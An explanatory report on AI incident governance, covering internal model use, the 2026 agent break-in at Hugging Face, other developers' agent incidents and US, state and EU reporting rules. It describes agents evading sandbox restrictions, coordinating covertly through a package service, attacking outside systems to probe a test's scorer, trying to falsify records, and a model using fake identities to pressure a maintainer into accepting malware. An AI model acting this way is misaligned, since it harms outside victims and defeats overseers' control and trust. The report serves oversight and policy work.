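The public gives no feedback on a model that a company uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the testing organization Apollo Research, gives two reasons to expect such use to grow. First, a model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer for that work than as a product. Second, a company that believes the first to build human-level AI will win most of the market has a reason to keep its best model, and any information about it,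 from competitors.

They acknowledged that their evidence for this was limited, because companies publish little about internal use. Their clearest example was GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before its release. A delay like that can be good for safety, and OpenAI spent much of it testing and improving the model. It becomes a problem when a company relies on the model for important work in the meantime and doesn't apply ordinary precautions to internal use.

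Internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones, since safeguards can make a model less useful and internal use puts the company's reputation at less risk. Internal models may have access to the systems used to train the next model. Stix and colleagues expect companies to find many of these models' faults only when something fails. An internal failure may affect people outside the company, as the break-ins during tests in 2026 did.

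Suppose a fault shows up in one conversation in a million. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it appears about 500 times that week. If 5,000 employees each have 100 conversations a week, it appears about once every two weeks, and the employee who sees it may dismiss it as an oddity. Employees have more expertise and better access to the logs than the public, so they may understand a fault sooner once they recognize it. But they work for the company that would have to delay its plans to fix it.

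To replace some of the missing feedback, Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for hidden misbehavior before internal use, set up a board to oversee that use, and limit which staff can use the most capable models. They also recommend giving selected government agencies the test results and a description of each model's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins. This information would help the agencies anticipate problems, but they would also need reports of failures after the model was in use to learn what had gone wrong.

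## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this or noticed at the time. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible, although OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed other cases in which their agents had interfered with outsiders' systems, several of which were more than three months old.

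### The warnings before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents could install software there through an internal package service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, agents in earlier training runs had learned to use this service to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended.

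Agents first wrote a file to the service on April 20. On May 12 one of them posted a message asking the others for a missing file, and by May 26 agents had reached the internet. That day, agents in a separate experiment found the access tokens of six Hugging Face users online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself 46 days later, in July, but OpenAI has no evidence that the May incident led to that attack.

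OpenAI's staff had three opportunities to intervene:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden access to the internet.
- On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
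- On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package service. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential, and told the software's developer about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some of the signals should have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board or of its significance. They seem to have treated the outage as a break-in on one server, when the more important fact was that agents were working together to get around their restrictions.

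The July repair held for less than two days. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on July 6. Three attempts to reach the internet through it failed that day, so a quick check would have suggested that the repair had worked. Agents reached the internet again by another route just after midnight on July 8.

### Two companies investigate the same attack

Agents entered the production systems that run Hugging Face's service on Saturday, July 11. Over the weekend they ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity tests, according to an account reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

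Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, July 13, according to the blogger Dubach's account of the company's technical timeline. The damage was limited partly by luck, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped running at the same time, around 01:30 on July 12. Outside investigators later concluded that some external process had probably ended the runs, but they don't know which.

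Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company had detected the intrusion with AI software that sorts through security alerts, and it also used AI to analyze the attacker's logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. A developer that wants to hear about its agents' attacks has a reason to give victims a quick way around those safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted security users.

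Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack when OpenAI contacted it on July 17, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on its own research systems prompted OpenAI to investigate, but at first nobody connected the activity with Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and warned the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

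On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its agents were involved and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the announcement did not mention the earlier warnings, the first of which was nearly two months old. An outsider who read only the announcement would have thought OpenAI was slow by about a week. Three days after the announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The full sequence came out in August.

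### What the investigations found

OpenAI invited two outside organizations to examine the agents' behavior: METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

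Some of the published figures look contradictory but measure different things. Redwood Research's version of the report lists 1.2 million entries on the message board, most of which were fragments of about 6,000 files. Redwood also reports that over 90% of 533 agents joined the attack, but those 533 were only the agents active on the board when the attack took off. Hugging Face first counted "more than 17,000" events, then about 17,600 actions in its later timeline. That timeline starts on July 9, two days before the break-in, because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's computers.

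OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that the agents wanted test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The investigators found that, within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check whether they had reached the answer by the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. OpenAI agreed in its August account that the attack did not improve their scores.

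Broken tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or at least 269, have targets that can't be exploited in the intended way. If so, OpenAI's models had been credited with solving at least 71 tasks that had no proper solution. Either the estimate is too high or some of the earlier scores included cheating that nobody caught.

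Many agents recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One hesitated because nobody had authorized it to harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, because the training sometimes rewarded it. Agents had also begun to share data with one another in ways OpenAI had not allowed.

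The outside investigators did not check that explanation. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company responded to the incident, and what fixes it planned. As a result, no outsider has assessed why staff let the test continue on June 27, which may be the most useful thing to know about the case.

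Three of the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. At first they saw about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They said this selection was too narrow, and OpenAI eventually gave them all 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board. They then traced 100 random messages back to their authors, and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They revised their report substantially after each of the later visits. The investigation would have been considerably worse if it had ended after the first two days, as originally planned.

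The records still had weaknesses. At least 96 transcripts contained false outputs that agents had inserted while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious ones, but could not rule out subtler ones. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts.

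OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after a plane crash.

### Did OpenAI's fixes work?

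OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family. On July 29 it found and shut down another version that it had missed. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that OpenAI also paused some model development for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model so far.

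OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like ExploitGym. If the monitoring software raises a severe alarm, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is a sensible response to June 27, when staff had an alert, understood roughly what was going on, and let the run continue.

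OpenAI offers three pieces of evidence that its safeguards would now prevent or catch such an attack, and all of them come from its own tests:

- Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.
- A separate system that reviews agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records it checked.
- Models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in public.

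The monitoring result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior, so the monitoring may still miss different behavior in the next incident. It also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. In July they did, often bluntly. They tried to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. A later model might reveal less of its reasoning. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one.

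A hundredfold reduction may also achieve less than it seems to. If 5% of 20,000 agents taking a test would break into outside systems, the reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to 10. Ten might still be enough for a serious break-in if they can still communicate. In July, a single agent found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face, and hundreds joined in after reading about its progress.

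Isolation failed again in the first real test of the new controls, 25 days after OpenAI published its August report. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026), an agent in a training run evaded OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25 it had disclosed the escape and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

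OpenAI responded faster this time, making the September escape public within about five days. In the earlier case, 56 days passed between the agents' first internet access in May and the July announcement. One case can't establish a trend, and OpenAI had said in August that some of its research systems still needed upgrades, so the new controls may not have fully covered this run. But the case is consistent with OpenAI having become better at stopping failures than at preventing them.

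On September 28, OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the model had become much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. In 2025, OpenAI had overruled uneasy testers and released a flattering update to GPT-4o, so the delay suggests that the company now takes staff warnings more seriously. It also suggests that two months of extra work had not eliminated unauthorized behavior from the next model.

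Better evidence would have to come from someone other than OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's argument that an independent investigation should establish whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A quicker check would be to give new agents a mix of hard and impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the research environment, with simulated companies outside it. An independent team could count how many agents escaped and measure how long the staff took to stop them.

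### Other companies search their records

A series of disclosures followed OpenAI's announcement on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed more than 141,000 past evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations. The models had been playing a game in which they had to retrieve a secret from a fictional network, but they had reached real networks.

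Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had got onto the internet during a test and hacked a company. The test was run by a contractor, Irregular, whose spokesperson said the cause was a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Irregular had also run the tests in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google about those hacks, and Google confirmed them on September 18, 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure. A contractor with several large customers is well placed to warn all of them when one discovers a fault, much as INPO warns nuclear plants.

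OpenAI also kept finding more incidents. On July 28, it said that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests. On September 24, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal on June 18. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. The next day, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, but that it had found no sign of a compromise.

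Two later disclosures by Anthropic were of a different kind. On July 18, its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This required no hacking skill, since the model only filled in a web form while following an instruction that nobody had thought through.

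The other case involved a more capable model, Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked it to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model tried to get malware into a real software project on GitHub, and invented several identities to pressure the project's human maintainer into approving it. Anthropic found that the model was very hard to divert, even when told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

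The table gives the dates of the main cases. A dash means the Associated Press timeline gives no date. The month of Anthropic's earliest case comes from Anadolu Agency (July 2026).

| Case | Happened | Noticed | Affected party told | Made public | Days from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | By July 13 (Hugging Face); July 19 (OpenAI) | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) | 5; 10 |
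| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | July 30 | 91–120 for the earliest |
| One company (Meta) | — | — | — | August 5 | — |
| Three companies (Google) | May | — | — | September 18 | 110–140 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | — | — | September 24 | 98 |
| Canadian archives (possibly OpenAI) | May 28 and June 9 | — | September 28 | September 28 | 123 and 111 |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | — | — | October 9 | 83 |
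| Software maintainer (Anthropic) | Summer | — | — | October 23 | 53–144, if between June and August |

The full timeline of the Hugging Face break-in is known. Hugging Face noticed it within two days, OpenAI's alert came after eight, and OpenAI told Hugging Face after nine and the public after ten. The other cases with a known date or month all took at least 83 days to become public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the Medicare intrusion and its disclosure, so the public and most customers judged the new model without knowing about the intrusion.

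The missing dates matter because a long delay can have two causes. A company may not know what its agents did, in which case it needs to search its logs sooner, or it may know and say nothing, in which case it needs a deadline for disclosure. Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the Medicare intrusion, but the 98-day total doesn't show how long OpenAI had known about it.

### Who noticed first, and from what records

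Hugging Face is the clearest case of a victim noticing an incident first. It had good monitoring and staff who understood AI agents, and the attack was large. The Philadelphia police site filtered out the false tip as ordinary spam, which protected the police but did not reveal that an AI model had sent it. Most organizations are probably more like the police site than Hugging Face, and might never notice a quiet intrusion.

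Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records of 141,000 runs. If each incident occupied a single run, a person who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. To find incidents this rare, a developer has to keep all its records, search them automatically, and know what to search for. The other developers learned what to search for from OpenAI's announcement.

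Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had tried and failed to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. The pattern matched activity that Transluce had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but the lab could not confidently say whose agents these were. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. On the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' contact with other government sites, Transluce had also reported a failed attempt on a US Education Department website.

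An outside organization's records can show that something tried to get into its systems, but usually not who sent it or why. The developer has the agent's instructions and reasoning, but may not know what happened in those systems. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the Hugging Face case by comparing credentials and server names, within a day after OpenAI found the credentials. They could have made the same comparison on July 16, when Hugging Face published its account of the attack, if OpenAI had been searching its own logs for the attack instead of asking whether it was a victim.

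## Laws and guidance on reporting AI incidents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the European Union already required AI developers to report serious incidents. But GovAI points out that the public learned of that year's incidents from developers' announcements, victims, independent researchers and government testers. The laws mostly apply once someone has suffered serious harm, and the agents had done little harm of that kind. Guidance that three US agencies published in October covers far more events but is voluntary.

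### California, New York and the EU

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
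- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
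- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the deception clause applies even if no harm occurs. The developer of the world's most capable model would not have to report the theft of its weights under this law unless someone was hurt.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer gives the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The office must review developers' reports, but the law does not require it to investigate them or allow it to demand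 a developer's logs. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue risks a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no penalty under the act.

One problem with copying aviation's reporting system is that engineers who report a failure may lose their jobs. SB 53 also addresses this, by barring developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it, whereas hospital staff who filed reports rarely got updates. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other engineers who notice an agent misbehaving would have to rely on California's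 general whistleblower law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The main difference from California's law is the reporting deadline, which National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives as 72 hours for most incidents and 24 hours for some. Reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the office will publish a yearly summary with recommended changes to the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

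Both states use computing power to decide which models to cover. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this misses much of the risk from agents, which also depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model usually can't see what happens on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the companies that deploy models.

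The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring software, must be reported within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other harm.

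Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". They can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets similar deadlines and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories must also analyze the root cause of an incident and include any related data on near misses in their reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

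| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code, for general-purpose models | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most capable models | Organizations that train or test advanced agents, voluntarily |
| Threshold | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; deception that raises catastrophic risk | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits |
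| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for some incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | EU AI Office | Affected parties and two federal centers |
| Near misses | Only some deception | Only some deception | Only as evidence about a serious incident | Yes |
| Training and internal use | Yes | Yes | Doubtful for models not on the market | Yes, the main focus |
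| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public-records requests | Annual public summary | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Public disclosure where appropriate |
| Investigation and shared lessons | State reviews reports; anonymized annual summary | Annual summary with recommendations | Developer finds the root cause; no duty to share lessons with other developers | Developer investigates and shares lessons; outside audits advised |

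### The October guidance

The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the federal guidance and released it on October 16, 2026. It lists ten practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. The agencies call these "super intelligence" or SI agents, which doesn't mean that the agents are smarter than people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order has told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents.

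According to the National Law Review, the guidance defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the operator's ability to oversee the agents. It defines a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system. An agent could cause one without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment or moving machinery when it shouldn't.

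The ten practices are:

1. Build technical controls. Give agents only the access their task requires, and send their network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses.
2. Prepare the organization. Run drills, set up a channel for outside reports, and start a training run or test only if senior leaders accept the risk.
3. Monitor for unexpected activity, including in agents' written reasoning. Operators can plant canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its permitted area.
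4. Test the monitors and keep agents from tampering with them.
5. Preserve and analyze evidence, including model weights, logs and blocked actions. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family.
6. Stop the activity. Shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and revoke any credentials they obtained.
7. Verify containment before restarting, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it.
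8. Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those who were not the final target, and share a timeline with them.
9. Notify the government. After any reports the law requires, voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI center and an NSA center.
10. Tell the public where appropriate, as early as feasible, in the wording that The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives.

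Several of these practices address failures in the Hugging Face case. A replay might have shown that OpenAI's July fix would fail, and a model from another family could have checked GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

The definitions exclude actions that an attacker causes. If an agent obeys instructions that someone hid in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed. They do the same when someone has deliberately planted a backdoor in the model. The exclusion makes sense for research, because an agent that exceeds its task unprompted has a different fault from one that follows an attacker's instructions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the two faults can produce similar headlines.

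The exclusion works less well for deciding what to report first, because an operator that finds an agent in someone else's network often won't know yet whether a hidden instruction sent it there. Reporting the event at once and classifying it later would be better. The same safeguard may have failed with or without a hidden instruction, and the operator would have to fix it anyway.

An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, also criticizes the exclusion. He complains that the document is written mainly for AI developers, although about half of the incidents he counted reached an outside party. His company sells security services to potential victims, but his complaint is partly fair. The guidance tells developers to notify victims but gives victims little help in spotting an agent themselves.

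### Plans for federal reporting

The White House has asked for more than the guidance does. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Unlike the guidance, the task force also covers jailbreaks. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. In early November, Hoefer said Washington was only starting to build these arrangements. The demand for immediate disclosure will have little force until companies know which events to report and whom to contact.

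Congress could replace the state rules with a single federal one. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require frontier developers to report any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control of a model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if nobody was harmed. It would override the reporting laws in California and New York. As introduced, it would not let the department demand documents about an incident. The bill had not displaced New York's law by late November, and the state was preparing to enforce that law from January 1.

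California's emergency office may let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules, if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. New York has a similar power, according to Davis Polk. The October guidance would probably not qualify, because it sets no deadline and makes sharing control incidents voluntary.

Companies can also set their own deadlines, as OpenAI did in the disclosure rules it published in September. A company can normally break or rewrite such rules without a legal penalty. Under SB 53, however, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to comply with its own published safety framework. If the framework included disclosure deadlines, the developer could be penalized for missing one. This gives developers a reason to leave firm deadlines out of their frameworks.

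### Two events under these rules

California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack came closer to meeting the law's deception clause, because the agents tried to falsify records of their actions. They did so during a test, but it was a test of hacking skill and wasn't designed to provoke deception of OpenAI. However, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't explain how to judge that. The officials' reading is defensible, which suggests the threshold is too high. New York's law would probably lead to the same result.

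OpenAI notified EU authorities. It connected its agents with the attack on July 20, so if the code's five-day deadline applied, it had until July 25. The deadline may not have applied, because the AI Act largely exempts research on models before they go on the market, and about 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after such a notice.

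Under the federal guidance, the attack was clearly a control incident, and the earlier warnings would probably have qualified too. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent gain forbidden internet access. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and "loss of control" included escape from a sandbox, OpenAI would have had to report this by early June, more than a month before the attack. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover an escape that causes no further damage.

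In the other event, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October.

The California, New York and EU rules do not seem to require a report about the visa forms, because nobody suffered serious harm and the model did not deceive its developer. Hoefer thinks the event looks a lot like a control incident under the federal guidance. That classification depends on whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant", and the guidance's near-miss category fits poorly because the model had already crossed the boundary. A report would be useful either way, because a model that switches to the real website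 when a practice one fails could do serious damage if the form were for a bank transfer.

Reporting deadlines help only after somebody discovers the incident. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to the TechRadar article. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, a report could have arrived as late as 87 days after the tip and still been on time. New York's 72-hour deadline would have reduced that to 75 days. Checking logs every week would have saved far more time than the stricter deadline.

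### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI recommended seven changes to the reporting rules in US states and the EU. Each would strengthen at least one step of the feedback loop:

1. Require reports of near misses. Warnings would then reach someone able to act (step 4) before anyone suffered harm.
2. Cover training, testing and internal use. This also helps with step 4, since outsiders often can't see failures there. California and New York already cover internal use, but only above their high thresholds.
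3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that someone other than the developer looks for the cause (step 5). The agreement between OpenAI and its outside investigators excluded how the behavior arose in training and how OpenAI responded.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something, which helps the right developer notice a failure (step 2). Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents had tried to hack Canada's national archives. An identifier would help, unless an agent that had escaped could remove it.
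5. Specify what data developers must preserve, so that a usable record exists (step 3).
6. Test safe harbors that reward candid, early reports. Companies would have less reason to keep a failure from the people who could act on it (step 4).
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. This covers the fix itself and its spread to others (steps 6 and 7), and part of step 8. Checking that a developer made the promised change is easier than checking that the change works.

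None of these recommendations makes a failure survivable (step 1), which depends on containment. They also depend on one another. Without investigators, mandatory near-miss reports would mostly just accumulate, and investigators would learn little if the developer had deleted the logs.

### Objections to wider reporting

A rule that covers every near miss could bury regulators in trivial reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting may burden both companies and authorities, particularly if someone has to review each report by hand. Nuclear regulators overlooked the Davis-Besse warning among trivial reports before the Three Mile Island accident. Anthropic found three break-ins among 141,000 test runs. If an agent had tried a blocked address in 1% of those runs and each attempt needed its own report, the company would have filed 1,410 reports of blocked attempts along with the three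 about break-ins.

Regulators could avoid most of this by asking for individual reports only when an agent gets past a control, and for totals when the control stops it. A sudden rise in blocked attempts would still show up in the totals. The best argument for counting small events at all comes from Paeth and colleagues, cited in Sidhu's paper, who argue that harms that look insignificant one at a time can be severe in aggregate.

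Reports can also expose secrets. A full account of how an agent escaped might help an attacker, or show a competitor how a company builds its models. Participants at a NIST workshop said investigators need prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but that these can contain sensitive information about other people, according to MeriTalk. California keeps incident reports out of public records for such reasons, and limits access to reports on internal use to officials who specifically need them.

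This secrecy is reasonable, but California shares the lessons from incidents very slowly. If the emergency office reviews an incident in February 2027, its annual summary may not mention it until January 2028. A developer that releases a model every 45 days would release about seven in the meantime. The office could instead send other developers a short warning within days, leaving out the company's name and any details that would help an attacker. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would not require a new law.

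A safe harbor could also let a negligent company escape punishment by being the first to report its own negligence. A candid report can reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is useful both to people trying to prevent the next incident and to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies will reveal as little as possible if the law gives their reports no protection, but protecting everything in the reports may deprive victims of evidence they need.

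An AI safe harbor could have limits like those on the FAA's waiver. It could reduce fines only for near misses that a developer reports promptly, and end that protection if the same failure recurs because the developer did not make the promised fix. Developers would then find it hard to report problems instead of fixing them. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems right, because nobody yet knows how much more candid a safe harbor would make AI companies.

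### Why reports don't become lessons by themselves

Even a complete set of reports reduces risk only if someone can compare them and act on the results. Sidhu and colleagues found that governments and researchers disagree about what incident reports are for. A report might be meant to provide enough evidence to establish an incident's cause, to flag the incident for investigators, or to be combined with hundreds of others to find patterns. Each purpose requires different information. California's four-item form could flag an incident, but it would rarely be enough to establish the cause.

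The disagreements extend to basic facts. The European Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but does not formally define the term. One company could give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped, so their response times would not be comparable. There is also no agreed way to count a failure that recurs. If one faulty model misleads customers at 200 companies, a database could record one incident or 200.

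Databases also classify failures differently. Some categories describe the cause, such as a flaw in training, and others the harm, such as financial loss. Sidhu and colleagues think it can be useful to apply several classifications to the same incident, because each helps answer different questions. But no classification in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, covers every record. A researcher who finds few incidents in a category therefore can't tell whether such incidents are rare or whether others haven't been labeled.

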